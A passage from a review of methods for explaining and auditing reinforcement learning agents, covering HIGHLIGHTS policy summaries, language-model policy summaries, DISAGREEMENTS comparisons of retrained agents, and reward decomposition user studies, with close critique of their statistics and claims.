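| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips had the clearer effect. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved the object scores both without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). It also improved choices between agents when there were no maps (p = 0.014), but the difference was not significant with maps. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were also better at identifying what each agent was trying to achieve. This makes sense because action values reflect the reward, so moments with large gaps between those values tend to involve what the agent is rewarded for. Because it relies on these values, the method also misses things that the reward doesn't cover.

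None of the saliency results reached significance. With random clips, saliency maps raised the share of correct choices from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062). With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, they raised the average score for written descriptions from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088), mainly because more people noticed that the agents responded to the area around Ms. Pac-Man. Judging by the test statistics, these p-values are one-sided, so they test only whether maps helped. Two-sided values would be about twice as large. A one-sided test can also miss harm. Adding maps to random clips halved the object score, which the paper reports as p = 0.965. A test in the opposite direction would give about 0.035, which is at least a hint that the maps misled people.

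### Why the maps added so little

Many participants seem to have ignored the maps. Fewer than a third of the participants' justifications in the first task mentioned the green overlay, and even fewer did in the second. Huber and colleagues think that a moving overlay is hard to follow, even though participants could pause the video. Some people in pilot studies also misread the overlay. They thought an agent was good because the highlighting covered many areas, when the agent had not yet learned which information mattered.

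The maps themselves may be part of the problem. When the researchers randomised the network's weights, they found that the maps depended on what the network had learned but did not adequately reflect its final layers. As a result, the maps did little to distinguish one action from another, so a viewer who wanted to know why Ms. Pac-Man turned left might have seen much the same map if she had turned right.

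Expertise in AI may matter too. Seventeen participants in the agent comparison had taken a course on AI or done research in it. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries with saliency maps averaged 2.5 correct choices out of three, compared with 1.6 for those who saw the summaries alone. Each group had only four or five such people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. It is still worth testing, because a professional auditor would probably know more about AI than most of the participants did.

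Huber and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent rewarded for eating power pellets does not necessarily rely on seeing them. The study's ground truth is therefore more reliable for the agents' goals than for the information they used, which makes the study a better test of summaries than of saliency maps.

The study also did not compare summaries with longer viewing, although an auditor deciding whether to approve an agent could watch it play for an hour. Each clip showed the chosen state and the ten states on either side of it, and each state lasted four frames at 30 frames per second, so five clips contained about 14 seconds of play. The results favour HIGHLIGHTS-DIV over the same amount of randomly chosen play.

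## Policy summaries written by language models

HIGHLIGHTS picks clips, and the viewer has to work out what they have in common. A language model can attempt that step by reading a record of many games and describing the patterns in it. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), short for Synthesized Summary using Large Language Models, introduced a method for doing this. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to longer games. Ofra Amir, who worked on both papers, also co-developed HIGHLIGHTS.

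### From recorded play to text

Most of the experiments used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and obstacles. In the Unlock task, the agent has 70 steps to open a locked door. SySLLM produces a summary in four steps:

1. Run the trained agent for 50 episodes.
2. At every step, use fixed rules to turn what the agent observes and what it does into English, such as "move forward". Store these captions with the episode number, the step number and the reward so far.
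3. Give the record to a language model (gpt-4-turbo in these experiments) with a description of the task and a list of things to look for, such as recurring behaviour, navigation strategy and differences between episodes.
4. Generate ten summaries and keep one.

To choose one summary, a second model converts each of the ten summaries into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. SySLLM averages the ten lists, ranks the summaries by their distance from that average, and keeps the fifth closest. Admoni and colleagues chose the middle of the ranking because they found that summaries near the average were more general and those farther away more specific.

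The language model has no access to the agent's network or action values. Because it does not rank moments by those values, its summary might include the delivery robot's damage to flower beds, which HIGHLIGHTS would leave out. The summary can include this damage only if the captions mention flower beds, and whoever writes the caption rules decides whether they do.

The last step favours typical summaries, so if only one of the ten mentioned a rare fault, SySLLM would probably discard that summary. Long records create a similar risk. In Crafter, a survival game in which players gather resources and make tools, a few episodes can be too long for the language model to read at once. SySLLM then summarises parts of the record separately and summarises those summaries, and either stage can omit a rare event.

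### Checking one summary

Admoni and colleagues published a full summary of an Unlock agent trained to open the door quickly. It describes the agent as turning towards the nearest key or door, "a straightforward heuristic of minimizing distance to the target". It also gives the length of successful episodes as about 15 to 25 steps, which fits the measured average of 20.25 for all episodes.

Other statements in the summary fit the evidence less well. It refers to 70 episodes, although the record contained 50 (70 is the step limit). It also reports no evidence of the agent getting stuck and describes no failures, but this agent opened the door in only 93% of test episodes, so a typical set of 50 would include three or four failures.

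The summary also attributes a "limited perception range" to the agent, although this agent had a wide view. The researchers had trained a second agent that saw only a 3-by-3 patch of the grid. Both agents' summaries describe their decisions as "heavily influenced by [their] immediate field of vision", so they fail to convey the main difference that the researchers had built into the agents. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it included an instruction to work out the agent's field of vision and a note that the agent might see only part of the grid.

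The prompt also stated that the goal was to open the door, so an auditor can't treat the summary's mention of that goal as a finding about the agent. Some CoinRun agents ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin, but a language model told that the goal was the coin might well describe them as looking for coins.

Admoni and colleagues compare claims from the summaries with performance figures, but the figures are often too coarse to test the claims. One comparison matches the claim that an agent "jumps gap consistently" with its 100% success rate at getting past lava. MiniGrid has no jump action, and the agent walks through a gap in the lava. The success rate doesn't measure how the agent moves, so it can't be used to check whether the agent jumps.

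### Agreement with experts

A better check used summaries written by six graduate students who had trained reinforcement learning agents. Each student watched a two-minute video of an agent and wrote a summary, following nearly the same instructions as the language model. The researchers split all the summaries into single claims and compared them, scoring 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match.

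Recall is the share of an expert's points that the language model's summary also covers. If an expert makes four points and the summary matches two fully and one partly, recall is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625. Precision is the share of the language model's claims that an expert accepts. To measure it, the experts also marked the claims they had not made themselves.

Across eight agents, recall averaged 0.840 and precision 0.839. Admoni and colleagues describe both as consistently above 0.8, but recall was below 0.8 for three agents and precision was below 0.8 for two. Recall was lowest, at 0.687, for the wide-view Unlock agent. The summary covered half of one expert's points and 92% of another's, so the experts differed considerably about what was worth reporting.

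A precision of 0.84 still leaves a fair number of doubtful claims. The three experts scored the summary of an agent in the Crossing task at 0.731, 0.808 and 0.846. These scores are consistent with a summary of 13 claims, of which the experts accepted the equivalent of 9.5, 10.5 and 11. All three rejected the plausible-sounding sentence "The agent frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles." The record contains only observations and movements, and neither would show an agent checking anything.

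The experts' judgements are also an incomplete check on the claims. The experts saw two minutes of play, while the language model had 50 episodes, so an expert might reject a true claim about something the video did not show, or accept a plausible claim that the video could not disprove. The experts and the language model had the same list of things to look for, so some of their agreement may come from the instructions.

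### Preference and identification

Admoni and colleagues recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 192. In the first task, participants watched two minutes of an Unlock agent's play, then rated a SySLLM text and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of the same agent. When asked which better conveyed the agent's behaviour, 75.5% chose the text. The text also received higher ratings on all eight questions, including clarity, usefulness and accuracy.

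This comparison somewhat favoured the text because participants had just watched full episodes, so another video had less to add. One of the eight questions was whether the summary offered insights not apparent from the first video.

Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted. One wrote that the agent sometimes turned for no obvious reason and that "The summary explains why." But the language model had no access to the agent's reasons and inferred them from the same kind of behaviour the participant had watched. People may therefore have preferred the text partly for its least reliable content.

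In the second task, which had correct answers, participants received either text or video summaries of the wide-view agent, the short-sighted agent and one that moved at random. They matched each summary to one of three short recordings of different agents. Both groups did better than chance. The papers describe the text group as performing equally well or better, but none of the three differences between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39), and the odds ratios (0.58, 0.76 and 1.39) fall on both sides of 1.

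That does not prove the two formats are equally good. If one group had been right 90% of the time, an odds ratio of 0.58 would put the other at 84%, a difference the study could have missed. The text group was significantly more confident about the short-sighted agent (p = 0.0008) but not significantly more accurate. Text could mislead an auditor in the same way, by making a judgement feel better founded than it is.

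### Explaining the record or remembering the game

Language models are trained on a lot of text about well-known games, so they may describe how people usually play instead of what the record shows. This can be hard to detect. For example, a language model would probably write that a winning Pong agent follows the ball, and the record would seem to confirm this even for the agents that relied on the opponent's paddle.

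Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, tested for this kind of borrowed knowledge by disguising a game, though they used explanations of single failures rather than summaries of whole policies. In Lunar Lander, the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft between two markers. The researchers asked GPT-5, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 to explain each of 44 failed landings from the agent's final states, actions and rewards. They then asked again after removing the game's name and reversing the order of the numbers that describe each state. GPT-5 graded the explanations, using a human-written explanation as the standard for correctness.

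When the game was disguised, explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became less correct but scored the same or better on the other measures, such as helpfulness and coherence. DeepSeek-R1's explanations improved on every measure. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues consider these results consistent with GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 relying on memory and DeepSeek-R1 relying more on the record.

The evidence for memory is fairly weak. The game's name also indicates what the agent was supposed to do, so even a model that reads the record carefully could do worse without the name. The scores changed modestly, and the researchers acknowledge that their disguise may not have hidden the game completely. GPT-5 also graded its own answers, with one researcher checking the grades. Newer models may behave differently. But for two of the three models, the explanations became less correct but no less readable, so an auditor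 should not judge such explanations by how well they read.

### Turning explanations into rules

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, built a system that checks an explanation by following it and seeing whether it leads to the same actions as the agent. A user asks a question, such as when the agent will take a certain action, and a language model translates it into a database query. Ordinary code then finds the states in which the agent took that action, converts each measurement into a level such as "low" or "high", groups similar states, and reports the levels that the common states in each group share. A template turns these levels into sentences. The researchers also tried three language models for this step, but the models left out information and presented some of the data incorrectly.

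To turn the sentences into rules, the system gives each pair of a condition c and an action a a weight. The version that worked best was

w(c, a) = N(c, a) / N(c)

where N(c) is the number of recorded states that meet the condition, and N(c, a) is the number of those in which the agent took the action. If 200 states meet a condition and the agent accelerates in 150 of them, the weight for accelerating is 0.75. In a new state, the rules add up the weights for each action over the conditions that hold and choose the action with the highest total. If no condition holds, they use the nearest one.

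Terra and colleagues tested the system on three standard control tasks and a simulated mobile network in which agents tilt the antennas. These are averages over several settings, with each measurement divided into just "low" and "high":

| Task | Conditions in the explanation | States that no condition covers | Same action as the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 11.0 | 2.1% | 74.0% |
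| Lunar Lander | 24.4 | 6.8% | 49.0% |
| Mountain Car (driving up a hill) | 7.9 | 0.0% | 81.8% |
| Antenna tilt | 16.0 | 2.2% | 78.2% |

A reader who followed the Lunar Lander explanation would predict the wrong action about half the time. Finer levels helped in some tasks, and with five levels the Mountain Car rules matched the agent in 91.6% of states. The researchers may have overestimated fidelity because they measured it on the same recorded steps they used to produce the explanations.

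They also let the rules control the system and measured the reward. In the antenna task, rules with six levels matched the agent in 80.2% of states and earned an average of 0.505 per step. A simpler set matched it in only 70.4% but earned 0.544, close to the agent's own 0.554. Rules can therefore earn nearly as much reward as the agent while describing it less accurately. An auditor who wants to know whether an explanation is true should check how often the rules and the agent choose the same action, preferably on new episodes.

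Summaries of teams also have to show who does what, and in what order. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) covers teams in which each agent has its own policy and sees only its surroundings, such as robots on a rescue mission. An algorithm, not a language model, combines the agents' records from one episode into a diagram of which agents completed each task, which tasks they shared and which had to come first. In a study, 20 participants saw this information as a table and a list of ordering rules, with the three most frequent plans from 100 episodes and how often each occurred. They answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly, compared with 3.1 when they saw a separate chart for each agent (p ≤ 0.01). Of seven ratings, only completeness improved significantly. The frequencies are useful when teams repeat their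 plans, but in the largest rescue task, with nine agents, all 100 episodes produced different diagrams, so the most frequent plan would represent a single episode.

### What an auditor would need

A SySLLM summary would be easier to rely on if every claim came with a count. According to its summary, the short-sighted agent "follows a right-wall method", moving forward until it meets an obstacle and then turning. A program could count how often in the record the agent turned right when it faced a wall. If it did so in 170 of 200 cases, the claim would hold 85% of the time. The auditor would also need to know how often it turned right with no wall ahead, since an agent that nearly always turns right is not responding to walls. Ordinary code should do the counting, because the language model got the number of episodes wrong.

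Admoni and colleagues suggest attaching clips to each pattern that the language model reports, partly to reduce false claims. Clips chosen to illustrate a claim will support it, so the auditor should also see the exceptions, in this case the 30 times when the agent met a wall and did not turn right. The counts and clips should come from episodes that were not in the language model's input.

Some claims cannot be fully checked by counting recorded events. One summary describes an agent as consistently avoiding lava, "demonstrating awareness of environmental hazards". A program can count how often the agent steps into lava, but nothing in the record corresponds to awareness, so the auditor should disregard the claim about awareness.

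Comparing a summary with counts and clips tests only what the summary contains. To find out whether a summary would leave out something serious, researchers could plant an unacceptable strategy in an agent, withhold the intended goal from the prompt, and check whether the language model reports the strategy. Neither SySLLM paper includes such a test.

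## Judging whether a retrained agent has improved

Developers often retrain an agent after an auditor has approved it, perhaps to fix a fault or prepare it for new conditions. The auditor then has to decide whether the new version is at least as good as the old one. Watching a HIGHLIGHTS summary of each version may not reveal how they differ.

HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by the gaps between their action values, and two versions of an agent trained on the same task will probably have their largest gaps in similar states. In Ms. Pac-Man, these may be the moments when a ghost is close. If both versions escape well, their summaries look alike, even if one has started wasting time in empty corridors. The summaries may also show different situations, and then the auditor can't tell what either version would have done in the situations shown for the other.

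Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, described both problems and proposed DISAGREEMENTS, a method that makes one summary of two agents. Other evidence suggests that understanding agents separately may not be enough to choose between them. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), counterfactual images helped people understand each agent's strategy but did not help them choose the right agent for a task.

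### Two continuations from one state

DISAGREEMENTS runs one agent, the leader, and checks at every step what the other agent, the disagreer, would do in the same state. It works as follows:

1. When the two agents choose different actions, save the state and let the disagreer play on alone for h steps.
2. Restore the saved state and let the leader continue until the next disagreement.
3. After ten games, score all the disagreements and keep the five highest-scoring ones, leaving out clips that overlap too much.
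4. Swap the agents' roles and repeat, because the leader determines which situations come up.

Each clip shows both continuations on the same screen, with a differently coloured rectangle around each agent. The method requires both agents' action values and a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

To score a disagreement, the method compares the states that the agents reach after h steps. Two agents may measure value on different scales, so in the version of the paper published in 2022, Amitai and Amir first rescale each agent's action values to run from 0 to 1:

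Q′ = (Q − min Q) / (max Q − min Q)

If an agent's action values range from −200 to 800, for example, a value of 600 becomes 800/1,000 = 0.8. An agent's value for a state is its highest rescaled action value there, and the method adds the two agents' values together:

V(s) = V_L(s) + V_D(s)

importance = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|

Here L stands for the leader and D for the disagreer, and s_L and s_D are the states they reach. Suppose two Frogger agents disagree at the edge of the river, and five steps later they value the results like this:

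| State reached | Leader's value | Disagreer's value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the leader | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| By the disagreer | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The importance is 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8, out of a possible 2. Amitai and Amir score the end states because a sharp disagreement may have no lasting effect. For example, one driver may overtake on the left and another on the right, and both may end up in the same place.

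### Disagreements that cancel out

The score is high when both agents agree that one outcome is better, but it can be low when the agents have different goals. Suppose a developer retrains a driving agent with more reward for speed. The old version values its own cautious outcome at 0.9 and the new version's fast outcome at 0.4, while the new version values the cautious outcome at 0.4 and the fast one at 0.9. The values for each outcome add up to 1.3, so the importance score is 0 and the summary omits a clip that an auditor would want to see.

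Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that DISAGREEMENTS treats all differences as differences in ability and ignores preferences. In one of their examples, a car merging into an occupied lane can either drop behind the other vehicle or speed up and pull in ahead. Their method looks for disagreements in which both agents strongly prefer their own action, value the starting state about equally, and are about equally satisfied with where their own action leads. The retrained driver could meet these conditions, since each version values its own outcome at 0.9.

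Neither method would help much if a new version of the delivery robot started crossing flower beds. Both versions would value the two routes almost equally, so DISAGREEMENTS would score the clip near 0, and Gajcin and colleagues' method would reject it because neither version has a strong preference. The auditor could instead review a random sample of disagreements, or count how often the two versions choose different actions in each part of the garden.

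### Frogger players and highway drivers

In their first user study, Amitai and Amir trained three Frogger agents that averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. They showed 74 people videos of each pair and asked which agent played better. Some participants saw a HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent, and the others saw two DISAGREEMENTS summaries, one led by each agent.

The DISAGREEMENTS group did significantly better on all three pairs. Judging from the effect sizes in the 2021 version of the paper, the group's success rate was about 49 percentage points higher on each pair that included the best agent (p < 0.0001) and 24 points higher on the other pair (p = 0.018).

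These differences are large, but the comparison was not quite even. Both agents appeared in every DISAGREEMENTS clip, so that group saw each agent in ten clips instead of five, and at a slower speed. Amitai and Amir also suspect that a single HIGHLIGHTS clip made the best agent look indecisive by showing it hopping between logs. The ranking of the two weaker agents is uncertain too, because it is based on averages from only ten games. An auditor who wants to know which agent scores higher can compare the scores without watching any clips.

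The second study is closer to an audit because its highway agents had different reward functions. One rewarded speed and keeping to the right-hand lane, another rewarded staying far from nearby vehicles, and a third rewarded speed with a clear road ahead. All of them also rewarded avoiding collisions. Forty-five people saw both kinds of summary and judged which agent in a pair showed a given trait more strongly.

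The results were mixed. DISAGREEMENTS produced significantly more correct answers for the first two agents (p = 0.014), but mainly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeping agent happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. On one question about the first and third agents, DISAGREEMENTS did worse, although not significantly (p = 0.187). Its clips showed the clear-road agent speeding along an empty lane, which made it seem to give distance less priority. Amitai and Amir left out the remaining pair because the two rewards were too similar, but an auditor comparing successive versions of an agent may often face such a pair.

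### Accepting or rejecting an update

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) asked people to decide whether to keep a new version of an agent. The agent moved around a grid, collected coloured balls and tried to reach a goal within 70 steps. It gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for each step. Participants learned these rules and practised the game.

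They then went through five rounds. In each round they watched the agent play and corrected any actions they disagreed with. A program searched a small set of previously trained policies for the one that best matched all their corrections so far, and offered it as the update. Participants knew that an update could make the agent worse. Except in the control group, they watched the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. Solomon and colleagues analysed the choices of 280 people in four groups:

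| Group | Demonstration after each update | People |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None, and the program adopted every update | 69 |
| Same board | Both policies on the board where the participant had corrected the agent | 62 |
| Random board | Both policies on a board drawn at random from a set of 18 | 76 |
| Salient contrast | Both policies on the board where their scores differed most | 73 |

The correct choice was the policy with the higher average score over the 18 boards. The control group's accuracy was the share of updates that helped, 65%. The paper charts the other groups' overall accuracy but doesn't state the percentages. The salient-contrast group was the most accurate, significantly ahead of the same-board group (p = 0.003) and of the random-board and control groups (both p < 0.0001). The choice of board therefore mattered, not just showing two policies side by side.

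The choice of board mattered most when an update had made the agent worse:

| Group | Rejected the worse policy | Accepted the worse policy |
|---|---|---|
| Same board | 42.0% | 58.0% |
| Salient contrast | 72.7% | 27.3% |

The reported test statistic (p = 0.0002) matches 40 wrong choices out of 69 in the same-board group and 21 out of 77 in the salient-contrast group. The control group had to accept every harmful update, and the paper gives no separate figure for the random-board group. The salient-contrast group was also slightly more accurate when the update had helped, so its members were not simply more suspicious of updates.

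People in the same-board group were better at judging whether the agent had improved on the board in front of them. When it had, they chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the salient-contrast group. But an update can correct the mistake someone has just pointed out and still make the agent worse elsewhere, which auditors may miss if they check a repair by replaying the original failure. The same-board group also rated its demonstrations higher for showing how feedback had changed the agent (5.06 compared with 4.55, p = 0.042), although it accepted worse policies more often.

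Some of the p-values are probably too small, because the tests counted every choice separately and each person could make up to five. A larger problem is that the program used the correct scoring rule to find the board with the greatest contrast. With that rule, it could also average the scores over all the boards and show the auditor which policy is better. The study shows how to make a known difference visible to people, but an auditor may be looking for a difference that the score doesn't measure.

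The board with the greatest contrast may also be unrepresentative. Suppose a new policy loses 1 point on each of 17 boards and gains 6 on another. Its average falls by 11/18, or about 0.61 points, but the demonstration would show only the board where it improved. Showing several boards alongside the average would be less likely to mislead.

Solomon has since described a second study in a seminar abstract also titled *Assessing Policy Updates*. The study used the arcade game FruitBot. Salient contrast again helped people judge updates, mostly those that had made the agent worse. The abstract includes no figures.

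### Describing only what has changed

A developer might also describe a new version in writing by listing how it differs from the old one. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested this idea with decision trees for an agent in a maze. Participants first memorised the simple policy of a player called Alice. They then predicted another agent's moves from either a complete tree or one marked "same as Alice" wherever the two policies matched.

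The trees of differences never did significantly better, even when they were about half the size of the complete ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly in any condition, and when both trees were large, people answered faster with the complete tree. Participants had to remember Alice's policy while reading the tree of differences, which may explain why they were slower. The agents' rules were short, and participants predicted actions rather than choosing the better agent, so a list of changes might still help with a policy too large to describe in full. For a small policy, the auditor should probably ask for the complete description.

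### Faults that both versions share

When a tree's output is "same as Alice", the reader gets no warning if Alice's move was bad. DISAGREEMENTS has the same limitation because it records a state only when the two agents choose different actions. If the new robot crosses flower beds just as the approved one did, the method never selects those moments. A crossing might appear in the lead-up to another disagreement, but nothing would mark it as a fault.

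This matters less if the auditor examined the first version thoroughly, since only the changes then need checking. But a fault that the first review missed can go unnoticed in every later comparison. Small changes can also add up. If each new version of a driving agent follows other cars one metre more closely than the last, no single comparison looks alarming, but after ten updates the gap has shrunk by ten metres. Comparing each new version with both the latest version and the first approved one would reveal the drift.

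Some shared faults have no visible effect under normal conditions. Two Pong agents that both rely on the opponent's paddle may play well and rarely disagree. Even if retraining fixes one, the two may still act alike in the ordinary game. The auditor could compare them with the opponent hidden, because an agent that tracks the ball and one that copies the opponent would then soon choose different actions.

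Another option is to compare the agent with something other than its predecessor. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, train a second agent, called a challenger, on recordings of the first agent's tests. Their system, Delta, starts both agents from the same state and reports a problem if

R(challenger) > R(agent) + δ

where R is the total reward and δ is a margin, set to 0 in the experiments. Delta found an average of 2,518 such cases in each of five simulated control tasks. It could reveal a weakness that the old and new versions share, provided the challenger has learned to do better.

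Delta compares both agents on the reward that the original agent trained on, so it cannot detect an unacceptable strategy that earns more than acceptable behaviour would. A challenger that went round the flower beds would take longer and earn less, so Delta would not flag the original agent. He and colleagues also claim that when a challenger fails to win, this confirms that the agent is close to optimal, but a challenger that learned only from recordings of the agent may never have seen a better strategy.

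A reusable set of tests would make the auditor less dependent on any one comparison. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes using a varied group of policies to find solvable situations in which many of those policies fail. An auditor could run the same tests on every new version and add a test whenever someone discovers a fault, including one that all the earlier versions had.

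## Reward decomposition and what it tells a viewer

An auditor who finds that an agent fails in some situation may still not know what the agent stood to gain from the action that led there. The action value measures that gain, but it combines everything the reward covers into one number. A racing agent might swerve to finish sooner or to avoid a crash, and the action value could be the same in both cases.

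Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the parts separate. The agent learns one action value, Q_c, for each named component c of the reward, and chooses the action with the highest total:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

A viewer sees these values as a bar chart, with one bar per component for each action. The bars have an advantage over a surrogate or a saliency map because the agent uses the values they show to choose its actions. Earlier researchers had split rewards into components to speed up learning.

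### Why one action beat another

To compare two actions, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the bars of one from the bars of the other. The result is the reward difference explanation, or RDX:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason to prefer a₁, and a negative one is a reason to prefer a₂. Suppose that a delivery robot can cut across a busy yard (action A) or wait for it to clear (action B):

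| Component | Action A | Action B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Delivery | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| Collision | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | +1 |

The robot chooses A, accepting 2 points of expected collision penalty for 3 points of delivery reward. If the penalty for a collision is 20 points and discounting is negligible, a collision value of −2 means an average of one collision in every ten such crossings. An auditor might find that rate unacceptable however large the delivery reward.

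The chart becomes hard to read when there are many components. The minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX, keeps only the differences needed to decide the comparison. Its first part, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of positive differences whose sum exceeds d, the total size of the negative differences. In the example, d is 2, and the delivery difference alone is enough because 3 > 2.

The second part, MSX⁻, shows why the agent needed every reason in MSX⁺. The threshold v is the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest member. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of negative differences whose total size exceeds v, with larger disadvantages preferred. Here MSX⁺ has only one member, so v is 0 and MSX⁻ contains collision.

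The short version can leave out a difference that an auditor needs. Suppose the differences are +6 for delivery, −3 for fuel and −0.5 for collision. Delivery again outweighs both disadvantages, so v is again 0 and MSX⁻ contains only fuel, the larger of the two. If the penalty for a collision is 50 points, the missing −0.5 represents an additional 1% chance of one. An auditor should therefore ask for all the differences.

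### Values that belong to another policy

The bars explain the choice correctly in the sense that their total determines it. They are also forecasts of future reward, and their accuracy depends on how the agent learned them. Each learning rule moves Q_c(s, a) towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′)

but the rules differ in the next action a′ that they assume:

- The hybrid reward architecture (HRA) uses the action that is best for component c alone.
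- Decomposed SARSA uses the action that the agent actually takes next during training, which is sometimes a random one.
- Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ), the rule that Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend, uses the action with the highest total over all components.

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, drQ converges to the correct component values of the best policy when the agent stores its values in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks, but the researchers also tested network versions of all three rules in a small grid world with cliffs, gold, a monster and two treasures, where they could calculate the correct values. Decomposed SARSA and drQ learned values very close to the correct ones, but HRA did not.

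One HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended. The bars for each reward component showed why. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, while any other move seemed to leave both the treasure and some gold within reach. The agent collected neither because each component's value was correct only for an agent pursuing that component alone.

In Lunar Lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues separated the crash penalty and the landing bonus from fuel costs and from shaping rewards, the small rewards that guide an agent during training. Even near the landing pad, the shaping rewards for speed and distance almost entirely determined the choices of the agents that had learned to land. A designer who cares about safe landings should know this, but it does not show that the agents gave no weight to crashing. If a competent lander can recover from either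 of two actions, the crash bars for those actions will be nearly equal, so the difference between them will be close to zero.

The bars also exposed a numerical error. Some HRA values for the speed penalty were large and positive, although a penalty can only subtract reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. An auditor can check the signs in the same way without knowing much about the task. However, the researchers were using their own tool in these case studies, so they did not show whether an outsider could find such faults.

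### A strategy game and four groups of viewers

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and had to attack one of four objects at each decision. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when it or its allies took damage.

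At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars and one saw both. At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these accounts on four basic points, each worth 25%: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

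People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Judging by figures in the journal version, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), the gap was about 23 points. To isolate the effect of each explanation, the researchers compared everyone who had seen it with everyone who had not. Reward bars had a significant effect (p = 0.0123) and accounted for about 5% of the variation in scores. Saliency maps had a weaker effect (p = 0.0858) and accounted for about 2%.

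The scoring probably favoured participants who saw the bars. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen them. About half of all participants saw bars, so roughly 58% of that half made the point, compared with 16% of the others. Making the point earned 25% of the marks, so this difference alone would raise the average of those who saw bars by about ten percentage points. The tutorial had described the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, which almost states the answer. Every agent of this kind maximises predicted reward, so knowing this would not help an auditor judge this particular agent.

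Eight participants noticed an error in the agent's values, and all eight had seen reward bars, which is a better sign that the bars are useful. The bars showed large predicted losses from attacking friends, even for actions that attacked enemies, although the trained agent attacked friends only when it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia" and attribute it to decomposed SARSA, whose values account for the random actions the agent takes during training. If hitting a friend loses the agent 100 points, half the targets are friends, and the agent acts at random on one turn in ten, its expected loss from random actions is 5 points per turn. With the study's discount factor of 0.9, the expected loss from later turns in a long game adds up to 45 points, which the agent will not incur once the random actions stop.

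These eight people were only about one in eight of those who saw the bars. They had also found a fault in the agent's forecasts, not an unacceptable strategy.

The explanations did not consistently help people predict the agent's next action. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. At another, everyone who saw only reward bars was wrong, perhaps because the agent's own health mattered and the bars did not show it. People who saw bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). The full display had 24 bars, and the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. The saliency maps shown to the group with both explanations were more detailed than those shown to the group with only saliency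 maps, so the benefit of combining the two is uncertain.

### Adding bars to a policy summary

Reward bars explain one decision at a time, so someone has to choose which decisions to show. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) compared HIGHLIGHTS, which selects high-stakes moments, with random selection. Some participants watched video clips of the selected moments, while others saw a still image of each with reward bars.

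The first study used four simulated highway drivers with different rewards for speed, changing lanes and keeping right. The second used three Ms. Pac-Man agents that preferred ordinary pills, power pills or ghosts. Participants compared reward components in pairs and judged which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. After exclusions, the highway study had 127 participants and the Ms. Pac-Man study had 159.

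People who saw bars did significantly better than people who saw clips, both on the highway (p between 0.014 and 0.018) and in Ms. Pac-Man (p < 0.001). HIGHLIGHTS clips beat random clips only in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002). Once people had the bars, the way the researchers selected the moments made no significant difference overall. Septon and colleagues report that HIGHLIGHTS did seem to help with two agents whose preferences were close:

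| What participants saw | Driver that put speed before lane changes | Ms. Pac-Man that put ghosts before pills |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% correct | 12% correct |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
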